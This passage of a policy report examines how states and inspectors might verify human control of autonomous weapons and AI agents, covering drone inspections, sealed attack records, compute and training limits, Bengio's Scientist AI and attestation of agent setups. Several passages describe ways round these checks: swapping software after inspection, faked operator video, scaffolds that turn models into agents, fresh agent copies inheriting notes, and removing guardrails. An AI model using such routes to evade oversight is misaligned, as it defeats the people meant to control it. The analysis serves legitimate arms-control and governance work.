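
If a drone cannot recognise targets, a secret connection to the trigger would not let it choose and fire on them by itself. Harack and colleagues therefore consider showing that a device's processors, memory, internal data links or power supply fall short of what full autonomy needs. Mittelsteadt suggests checking for AI chips, which do many simple multiplications in parallel. Unlike most safeguards on weapons, the lack of such a chip would still limit the device after a software update. Inspectors also would not see any code, although the processor and power supply would give a rival some idea of what the sensors can handle.

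Specialists disagree about how much a missing chip proves. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) argues that its absence from a recovered drone would be strong evidence that the drone had no autonomous capability. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors. His caution seems justified, at least for simple weapons. Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, which suggests that shooting at whatever moves takes little computing power. Checking for the chip works better for large, fast vehicles, where Mittelsteadt expects an ordinary processor to be too slow.

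An AI chip's presence doesn't prove a violation either. Kallenborn notes that a drone may use an AI chip and machine vision to steer its final approach while a person still chooses the target. A ban on such chips would rule out that drone and probably some obstacle-avoidance systems, which is much more than it needs to restrict. What the ban allows would also change as programmers fit better models into smaller processors.

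Technicians could get round the limit by fitting another circuit board after the inspector leaves. They could also leave the drone as it is and have a ground computer analyse its video and send back the order to fire.

### Keeping the approved software in place

A third approach is to permit capable computers but only approved models. The prover must show that the model obeys the rule and that the drone contains that model. The second is difficult to show because, as Altmann notes, even if inspectors could read the control program and found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

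In the least speculative solution that Harack and colleagues describe, technicians load the approved model into the drone at a facility that both sides have checked. The drone encrypts the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware, and an inspector records a fingerprint of the encrypted copy. She can later compare this with the fingerprint of the copy in a drone in service, or perhaps in a wreck, without being able to read the model. The hardware would destroy the key if someone broke the device open. Harack and colleagues know of no such hardware and guess that building it might take several years of focused effort.

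Another proposal is to use chips that refuse to run a model without a licence. A stricter version ties one model permanently to one device, so that the device runs nothing else and the model runs nowhere else. This would close the update loophole by banning all updates, including repairs. Armies change their software often, and an agreement that stopped them from fixing a faulty targeting program could make the weapons more dangerous.

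Mittelsteadt considers ways to detect changes to a weapon's code between inspections. An inspector could record a fingerprint of the code and check it against a new one later, or the owner could fit a device that periodically broadcasts a new fingerprint. But a fingerprint shows only that the code has changed. Inspectors couldn't tell a navigation fix from a new autonomous attack mode by the fingerprint alone, so they would have to approve every routine update to the fingerprinted code.

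Mittelsteadt's other idea uses Van Eck radiation, the faint radio waves that electronics emit as they run code. A sensor on the drone would record the normal pattern during an inspection and report unfamiliar ones. In research funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time, but that experiment did not involve a government trying to fool the sensor on its own weapon. He notes that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also alter the emissions, so a drone might raise an alarm whenever it flew somewhere new. The sensor also collects no data while the drone is switched off.

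None of these methods can confirm that a person gives the remote command. The approved model could remain installed and wait for its order, while a program on the ground approves every request.

### Sealing a record of every attack

Altmann concludes that inspectors have practically no chance of confirming in advance that a drone can't attack by itself. He and Gubrud would instead require a person to control each attack and have this checked afterwards. They also recommend routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test and keep remotely operated weapons, but their scheme relies mainly on a sealed record.

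For each attack by a remotely operated weapon, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves with personal electronic keys, without which the weapon does not work.
2. The control station records what the operator sees, the commands she gives, and a video of her hands on the controls.
3. When she orders the weapon to fire, the station computes a commitment to the recording from just before she selected the target up to the order. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores this fingerprint with the time.
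4. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time, along with a fingerprint of the weapon's own data. The station sends its fingerprint and time to the weapon over the control link, and the second box stores those too.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the fingerprints and times and check that the boxes work. The recordings stay with the state.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recording of a particular attack and checks that it still matches its fingerprint.

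The organisation can also check whether the station sealed the order before the weapon fired. An order sealed at 14:03:07 could have caused a shot at 14:03:09, but an order sealed after the shot could not have. The station's fingerprint in the weapon's box shows that the two were in contact around the time of the attack.

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed that the organisation open records when it had evidence of a violation. Altmann's later version adds random checks. Suppose one attack in a hundred broke the rule and its recording would show it. If the organisation opened *n* recordings at random, its chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent for 100 recordings and 95 percent for 300. A state that had carried out tens of thousands of attacks would therefore need to open only a small share of its recordings.

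Armies already record their remote attacks, according to Altmann, so to adopt the scheme they would mainly have to add the fingerprints and the boxes. Harack and colleagues say it involves no speculative technology. They are less optimistic about rules that a chip would enforce, for example by shutting the weapon down if nobody had approved a shot. The checks would take up computing power, the owner could study them to find ways around them, and few armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

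Fingerprints can prove that nobody has changed a recording since the attack, but not that the recording shows what really happened. A government could film an officer with his hands on the controls while a program gave the orders. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they rely on several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together. Convincing fake video was much harder to make in 2013 than it is now, so the film of the operator's hands is probably weaker evidence than they assumed.

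Gubrud and Altmann also propose registering every remotely operated weapon, but the treaty organisation could learn about an attack by an unregistered weapon only from witnesses, wreckage or intelligence.

The scheme also reveals slightly more than its inventors claim. Each fingerprint comes with a time, so a thief who stole the list would learn how many attacks a country carried out and when, though the inventors say the thief would learn nothing useful. Harack and colleagues suggest combining many weapons' fingerprints into one and sending it daily or weekly, which hides the size of the fleet. Opening a recording exposes much more, including what the sensors can see and how officers choose targets. Altmann would therefore wait until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which he thinks could take months but probably not much more than a year.

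That delay makes the scheme much less useful against a surprise attack. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A recording that a government hands over nine months into a war comes too late for that, but it can still expose a pattern of illegal attacks and deter officers who expect someone to review their decisions. To detect large secret programmes, Gubrud and Altmann rely on the long development and testing that powerful autonomous weapons would need, which they think would be hard to hide.

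### Evidence from wrecks and radio signals

The sealed record depends on the prover's cooperation. Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, is more interested in evidence that others can collect without that cooperation. Traditional arms control monitors how states make or acquire weapons, which suits nuclear arms because they need special materials. Making a drone autonomous may take only some extra code, so he would focus on what happens in combat.

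He lists several clues. A weapon that reacts within a fraction of a second probably isn't waiting for a person's command. Several hundred drones that adapt together to events are unlikely to each have a pilot. A crashed drone may contain flight logs and images, and if it has no way to receive commands, it almost certainly acted autonomously. Altmann also says that very fast reactions and swarms that would need an implausible number of operators are grounds for opening the sealed recordings. The two approaches fit together because the clues suggest which attacks to examine and the recordings can settle whether a person gave the order.

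The clues alone are often ambiguous. Hundreds of drones may be following a preprogrammed route. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators rarely have an intact copy for comparison. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had hunted down retreating soldiers by itself. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could do so. A sealed recording might have shown who was right.

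Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, and they need that many because they lose so many. These losses have left a great deal of wreckage, and the fighting has been heavily filmed for years. Yet public information still doesn't always show how much people were involved in a given attack, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

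Jamming has made a radio link an unreliable sign that a person is in charge of a drone. Harack and colleagues note that electronic warfare greatly reduces the range and usefulness of remotely piloted weapons that depend on radio. Armies can respond by giving drones more autonomy, because an autonomous weapon can in theory keep working after it loses its operator's signal, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck and the drone loses contact a kilometre away, then follows the truck with its camera and hits it. A person chose the target, and the wreck contains a working receiver. But the wreck might look exactly the same if the drone had switched to a different truck after losing contact.

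Listening posts could also make the opposite mistake and take a drone flown by a person for an autonomous one. Some pilots control their drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. Such a drone may send no radio signal even though a person flies it all the way to the target.

Jamming can also disrupt Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, because the control station sends its fingerprint to the weapon just after the shot. If jamming cuts the link at that moment, the weapon's box lacks the fingerprint and a legal attack looks suspicious. Altmann plans for drones that destroy themselves in the attack to send their data to the control station beforehand, which also requires a working link. If the treaty organisation excused every gap that a state blamed on jamming, the state could hide autonomous attacks, but excusing none would mean accusing many armies that had obeyed the rule.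 Altmann acknowledges that the procedure for self-destroying weapons and the possible ways to cheat still need study.

### A button press is not a decision

All these methods look for evidence that a person acted, but an operator may press the button by reflex, as the American delegation quoted earlier observed. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes the same danger in current military AI, where fast systems leave less time to check information and operators may start approving whatever the computer recommends. The problem extends beyond weapons. *Liable, but Not in Control?*, a study of automated decisions, uses "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. Its examples include border searches based on airline passenger records.

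Gubrud and Altmann answer this mainly with rules about the conditions in which people decide to fire. The commander would need enough information to tell fighters from civilians and weigh the harm to civilians without relying on the machine's assessment of the target, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator would have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire, and a treaty might ban controls that read brain signals. Neither the commander nor the operator could blame the technology for a bad decision. Gubrud and Altmann criticise a US Defense Department directive for requiring an operator to "select" targets without making clear whether it is enough to move a cursor, or to say "Go" when the computer shows a single group.

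Rules like these give a reviewer something to look for in the recordings. If an operator approved forty strikes in ten minutes, she had an average of fifteen seconds for each. If the screen showed only a coloured box around a blurred shape, she can't have known much about the target. A reviewer can therefore tell from a recording when nobody could have made a proper decision, but can't confirm that someone did make one, because an officer who studied a clear picture for five minutes may still have made up his mind before he looked.

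The standard would also bar commanders from relying on machine target recognition, so they would lose much of what armies buy AI for. Many attacks in which a person does think carefully would be illegal. Gubrud and Altmann make an exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells, because these defences may have to fire before anyone can react. A person would still have to supervise them and be given as much time as possible to intervene.

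Other specialists doubt that anyone has defined human control well enough to verify it. In his Lieber Institute article, Masoud Zamani argues that "meaningful human control" has not yet become a clear and enforceable standard. He reports the American position that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers that advised governments, set out challenges and possible solutions in *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), on lethal autonomous weapons systems, but did not propose a verification regime. Harack and colleagues cite it on problems with demonstrating human control and on concerns about schemes that rely on logs.

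iPRAW's statement on human control said that operating limits around an autonomous weapon may help a commander contain its mistakes, but they don't make the weapon itself more predictable. An officer may therefore approve an attack carefully and on good information, and still not know what the weapon will do next. The statement also warned that states' own reviews of their new weapons are not sufficient, which is a strong reason to want an outside check, even an imperfect one.

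### What the UN talks decided in 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its expert group on these weapons adopted a final report by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the report sets out "elements for an instrument", meaning material governments could use to write new rules, but leaves open whether those rules would be binding.

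Most governments wanted to go further. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva in November, Russia prolonged the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Guardian's account in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

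The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group is to write an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. News accounts of the outcome mention no agreement on verification. States also failed to review how they were carrying out the convention's existing rules, because they could not agree on procedure.

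The lack of any agreement on verification fits a pattern that Harack and colleagues describe. States have tended to favour weak, indirect checks, in which each government sets up its own system for following its own reading of the rules and other governments see very little of it. A country could then report that it has human control of its drones without showing anyone a control station or a recording.

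Altmann suggests that governments could start sealing records of their remote attacks without waiting for a treaty, and give the records' digital fingerprints to an intermediary that both sides trust. If someone later accused a government of an autonomous attack, it could release the record, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it since it was sealed.

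## Does limiting how a model is trained limit how far it can act alone?

The checks on armed drones can all be defeated by loading different software after the inspector has left. A limit on training applies before there is a model to load. Governments could cap the computation that goes into a model, forbid developers to train it on long tasks, keep certain material out of its training data, or require a design that pursues no goals. Each of these can reduce what an agent accomplishes alone, but none makes a person approve its actions. Approval depends on the scaffold, which can run a weak model in a loop for a month as easily as a strong one.

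### How training makes a better agent

The more steps a task has, the more chances an agent has to make a mistake. Suppose that settling a batch of invoices takes a hundred steps and that any mistake spoils the batch. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish about 37 percent of batches, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. If more training brings it to 99.9 percent, it will finish about 90 percent. The training also raises the length of job it has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to 693. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this is only a rough guide, but a small gain in reliability can lengthen a model's time horizon many times over.

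Developers improve reliability in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, most of it human writing. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning. One important kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the tasks involve tools and take many steps, the model is practising what an agent does.

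### Two proposals for a ceiling

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the gravest risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. He calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A general system can do many kinds of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for, and an intelligent one matches human experts. He classes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as intelligent but narrow.

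His rules become stricter as a model combines more of these properties. A developer could train a model that is strong in one without telling anyone, but would have to register a model strong in two. A national authority would have to approve the safety plan for a model strong in all three before training began.

Aguirre would also limit computation, whatever the model's properties. He would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used when he wrote, and running any system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. That speed is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach together. An ordinary agent needs at most a few dozen chips, so it would run far below this limit. To stop developers from dividing a large training run into small ones, he counts all the computation that feeds into a model. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the original model's training. If a developer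 trains a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation, the small model's total includes the training of both.

The ceiling is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre calls computation "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and he doubts that a ceiling would stop a dangerous mixture of the three properties unless it were quite low. He relies on liability for that. Developers of such systems would have to pay for any harm, even if they were not at fault, unless an approved auditor or agency accepted that the system was safe or lacked one of the properties. A model would count as "passive" only if it could do almost no many-step work without a person, even after modest modification. The auditor would therefore have to judge both what the model does now and what it could do after other people modified it.

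A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, sets a much lower ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the leading models of the time had used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, because between 50 and 100 models were already above the ceiling and anyone could download many of them.

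| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Ban on post-training existing models above | No separate limit; counts towards the total | 10^23 FLOP |
| Registration or approval above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Ban on running speed above | 10^20 FLOP per second | None |

Under the MIRI draft, a developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over the training code and data in advance, under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. They can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worry them. This is far more access to an AI laboratory than either country has ever given the other's inspectors, and it would expose trade secrets, which makes states reluctant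 to accept inspections.

Specialists who propose training limits disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four named thresholds, with bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only the MIRI draft had a numerical ban on post-training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a dispute over whether a ceiling should count only pre-training or also post-training and the computation used to run the model. It describes training thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be high-risk, which is a more modest role than substituting for a cap on autonomy.

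### How closely computation tracks time horizons

There is good evidence that more computation makes better models when other things stay the same. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 text models of very different sizes within eight months, too short a time for training methods to improve much. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses these models to estimate how performance rises with pre-training computation. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training computation, performed at or above the level this trend predicted.

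But OpenAI's next model broke the pattern. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less total computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI stresses that the exact figures are uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, the level of Aguirre's ceiling, if it had followed the growth of earlier GPT models. OpenAI built a better model while staying below that ceiling.

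The computation used to train a model is only loosely linked to how long the model can work alone. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, both at a 50 percent success rate. METR later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20 percent. Even after correcting for that, the horizon grew about fiftyfold, while training computation rose by roughly ten times at most.

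Better methods explain much of the gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, each FLOP would have become about fourteen times as effective between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025. The link between computation and ability therefore still holds after adjusting for progress in methods, but a treaty limit set in raw FLOP doesn't adjust automatically.

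If the threefold annual trend continues, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 will produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025, nine times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Both proposals let an international body lower the ceiling, but it has little room to do so. To keep models no more capable than 10^24 FLOP allowed in 2025, it would have to cut the ceiling to 10^22 FLOP after a little more than four years. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much computation in about a week, and the MIRI draft allows anyone to own that many without monitoring. Its drafters acknowledge the problem and would also restrict research on better training methods, but that restriction is much harder to check.

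Daley noted that a training ceiling also does not account for what a model gains by using more computation while it answers. Scher and colleagues list these gains as an early sign that their agreement may rely too much on the older way of making progress.

### A ban on practising long tasks

OpenAI's shift to post-training suggests a more direct proxy: limit the reinforcement learning in which a model practises long tasks with tools. A rule might forbid this training, or cap its computation or the length of each practice task. An inspector would check the training code for the tools available, the scoring program and the number of steps in each attempt. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods could impose such a limit if the parties left this kind of training off it, although the list is meant to catch new methods of any kind.

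*DeepSWE* (2025) provides direct evidence that this sort of practice matters. The Agentica project and the company Together AI trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on about 4,500 real software problems, in a loop where it could search files, edit code and run programs. Its score on a standard set of software repairs rose from 23 to 42 percent. The training took six days on 64 H100 chips, which is at most 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and less in practice because chips seldom run at full speed.

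That result supports the proxy but also shows how hard it would be to enforce. The practice nearly doubled the model's success rate, yet it took no more than a third of the computation that the MIRI draft allows for post-training. The developers would still have needed approval under the draft's lower threshold, and 64 chips exceed its limit for unmonitored clusters. But a government that wanted to build agents in secret could hide 64 chips far more easily than the thousands needed to pre-train a leading model.

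Limiting the length of practice tasks would leave more useful models legal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "myopic" AI, which optimises for immediate rewards or over short periods, and Aguirre mentions myopic models with weak planning ability as a possible way to keep a general system from becoming autonomous. A developer might train a model only on tasks that take a person less than an hour. The model would get no direct practice in pursuing a week-long plan, but a scaffold could still divide a week's work into short pieces and feed them to it one at a time. It would take testing to find out how much worse it would do at this than a model trained on long tasks, and the answer probably changes as models improve.

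A ban based only on tools and the number of steps would also forbid a lot of harmless work. Companies would lose most of what makes coding agents useful, even where a person approves every change to the finished program.

### How cheaply a capable model becomes an agent

Suppose a government enforces such a ban and developers sell only models that answer questions. The models can still plan, because they are trained on human writing, which is full of plans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a model with no post-training can pursue a goal if the scaffold writes that goal into its input at each step. The model then produces what a person with that goal would probably have written, and the scaffold carries it out.

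*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a scaffold can add by testing GPT-4 Turbo on real software problems. The model solved 1.3 percent of the problems when it received the relevant files and had to write a repair in one go, and 12.5 percent when it worked in a loop with commands for searching, editing and testing. The weights were the same in both tests, so any limit on training would have applied equally to both. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo, but a scaffold can still add capability without further training. The MIRI draft explicitly leaves prompting, meaning changes to a model's instructions, out of its list of controlled methods.

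Small amounts of training can also add a lot of capability. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues taught an open model to reason at length before answering, using only 1,000 example questions with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 400 times less than the level at which the MIRI draft begins to monitor. The model then beat o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. Aguirre's accounting would catch it in principle, because the total would include the training of the Google model that produced the worked solutions. But an inspector with only the finished weights would struggle to work out where the examples came from.

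These experiments tested mathematics and short software repairs, which are much easier than running a business for a month. They do not show that changes requiring little compute can turn any model into an agent that works reliably for days. They do suggest that converting a model takes little compute compared with pre-training it, so a limit on pre-training alone would leave conversion open to many more people than could do the pre-training.

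Anyone can attempt that second stage on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that the leading models' new abilities will probably reach the public, without restrictions, within a year, because open models that run on a personal computer follow so closely behind. If only some countries adopted a training limit, their developers would soon face open models from elsewhere with the abilities it was meant to prevent. A worldwide limit would stop new open models from exceeding it, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

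### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer could instead keep a model from learning unwanted skills by using a program to filter out training documents that teach them. An inspector could rerun the filter on the training data to check that the developer had used it.

In the most informative experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biological topics from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to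 suppress the knowledge after pre-training.

That is a strong result because earlier attempts to make models resist retraining proved fragile. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported protections that survived hundreds of steps of further training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues showed that tests of such protections can easily overstate how durable they are.

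Even the stronger result covers little retraining compared with the proposed ceilings. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of what a developer could use without oversight under the MIRI draft. A larger model would need more computation for the same text, but the experiment still tested far less retraining than a determined government could do.

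O'Brien and colleagues also showed that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its input, for instance through a search tool. This finding matters more for autonomy because agents get much of their information this way. Filtering might keep a model from knowing how to operate a particular weapon, but a scaffold could give it the manual.

Filtering also works best on clearly defined topics. A program can recognise an article on the genetics of a virus, but no comparable set of documents teaches a model to act alone, because recipes, repair manuals and detective novels all show people pursuing a goal through many steps. Developers could leave out records of AI agents at work, which would remove some practice with tools, but removing planning itself would take away much of what makes the model useful.

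### A model with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose changing what a model does rather than what it knows. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities but would not try to bring about any outcome. They divide agency into affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Their design removes goals, minimizes affordances and keeps the intelligence.

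Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and weighs each by how well it fits and how short it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

If two theories fit equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, it gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. The second part, called the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

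P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

If a user asks about an unpaid invoice, an ordinary model might draft a threatening letter, while Scientist AI would give the probability that the customer will pay by Friday.

Several features are meant to keep the system from forming goals. Every question has one correct probability under the theories, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. The training data are fixed, so it earns no reward for changing anything in the world. It also keeps no memory between questions. To stop it from learning to imitate people, who do have goals, the training treats a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and whether the sentence is true as a separate, hidden variable. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, users could also ask for a forecast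 in a world where the system doesn't exist.

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the idea. Its *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare when training starts and that training does not directly reward them. The approach also depends on methods for learning theories working at full scale. When Bengio and colleagues published the plan in 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

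The weak point of an autonomy cap is outside the model. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having a scaffold carry out the answers. The 2026 proof's guarantees also do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system. If someone built the accounts agent this way, the scaffold would pay the invoices without a clerk's approval, even though the predictor has no goal of paying them.

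As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy as a guardrail. It would estimate the harm from each question or answer and withhold the answer if the risk passed a threshold. The guardrail could also monitor ordinary agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. This might well prevent damage, but it doesn't enforce the test rule. Paying a genuine invoice does no harm, so the guardrail would allow it without a person's approval. It would stop an unapproved payment only if someone had also added the approval requirement, and its owner could remove that requirement or the whole guardrail.

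An outsider would find it easier to check a system's design than to confirm that it has no goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why good behaviour becomes weaker evidence about a system's goals as the system grows more capable. A system with the wrong goals may still be helpful and compliant because that serves its goals. Inspectors could instead read the training code and confirm that it contains no reinforcement learning and no reward from the outside world. They would need to see the code before or during training, because nobody can reliably determine this from the finished weights.

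### How the training limits score

The ratings below are judgements of each limit against the test rule, based on the evidence above. The ratings for Scientist AI are the least certain.

| Limit | Missed violations | Excess restriction | Drift | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training FLOP | Many: smaller and existing models can still run as agents | Low at 10^27, high at 10^24 | High: about threefold a year | Days to months if the chips exist |
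| Ban on long-task reinforcement learning | Many: scaffolds and short-task training remain | High: most useful agents | Moderate | Days or weeks |
| Data filtering | Nearly all, as planning is everywhere in the data | Low for one topic, very high for planning | Moderate: tools supply what is missing | Minutes with a search tool, longer by retraining |
| Goal-free design | Many: a scaffold can supply the goal | High if compulsory for all models | Probably low | As long as it takes to write a scaffold |

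### The case for training limits and the case against

The best argument for a training limit is that it takes effect before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, a government has to guard every copy and watch how people run it. Scher and colleagues say they chose to restrict training partly because controlling finished models would require more invasive measures. They would have preferred to limit abilities, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so a training limit has to be cautious and apply to something inspectors can count in advance. Very large training runs also leave evidence while they are under way, as Daley argued.

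A ceiling on training also lengthens breakout time, but control over hardware lengthens it more. The ten thousand chips that would need 116 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI ceiling, in less than 12 days. Engineers would also need time to prepare the data and fix failures. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country that keeps its chips might break out quickly, and estimate that it could need a decade or more if it had neither chips nor the factories that make them.

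The strongest argument against training limits is that they restrict the wrong stage. A capable model without agentic training may become an agent after a few days of further training, or with just a better scaffold. Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote, saying it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A strict enough limit would avoid the problem by keeping all models weak, but hospitals and software firms would then lose capable models that wait for a person's approval at every step. Such a limit would also face strong commercial pressure, since the most influential AI systems are likely to be fully autonomous agents, according to *From AGI to ASI*.

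The weight each argument deserves depends on what the parties want to prevent. If they want to stop anyone from building an agent that can carry out months of difficult work alone, a low ceiling on training computation would help for as long as they could keep lowering it. But the test rule forbids an AI system to move money without approval, and models that companies already sell can move money without approval. No ceiling on future training would stop them, so a government that wants the clerk to approve payments has to look at how the accounts agent runs.

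## Can outsiders confirm how a deployed AI system is set up?

An inspector may find "make a payment" on the accounts agent's approval list, but an employee can delete the line as soon as the inspector leaves. Remote attestation, in which the hardware sends its signed statement over a network, offers a more lasting check.

### What an approved configuration would have to fix

An attestation is only useful if the verifier has something to compare it with. The parties to an agreement would have to write down a configuration that obeys the test rule. For the accounts agent, that configuration would need at least five parts.

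| Part | What the parties would fix | How a breach could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The fingerprint of the exact weights | The scaffold sends some requests to a different model elsewhere |
| Scaffold | The fingerprint of the loop and its settings | The loop starts another program that is not on the list |
| Tool list | Every tool, and the accounts and addresses it can reach | A general tool such as a web browser can log in to a bank |
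| Run length | What starts the 24-hour clock, and what a new run may inherit | A fresh copy continues from the old copy's notes |
| Approval step | Which actions stop the loop, and whose signature restarts it | A script holds the signing key |

The tool list would probably cause the most trouble. A scaffold can easily stop when the agent calls a tool that only makes payments. But an agent with a web browser or a command line could pay through the bank's website, start a training run on a rented server or launch a copy of itself, and the scaffold would record only that it had opened a page or run a command. The parties could ban general tools, which would severely limit most coding agents. They could also put a checkpoint on the network, like the one Mittelsteadt proposed putting inside weapons, that lets the agent reach only listed addresses.

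Limits on run length are also hard to enforce. The configuration could require the scaffold to delete an agent's notes after 24 hours unless a person decides to keep them. That would stop an agent from running for 23 hours and handing over to a fresh copy, but only if the agent had nowhere else to write. The accounts agent can leave a message in the mailbox or a remark in the ledger, and the next copy will read it as part of its normal work.

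### How a machine reports its own software

Attestation usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. The key should never leave the chip.
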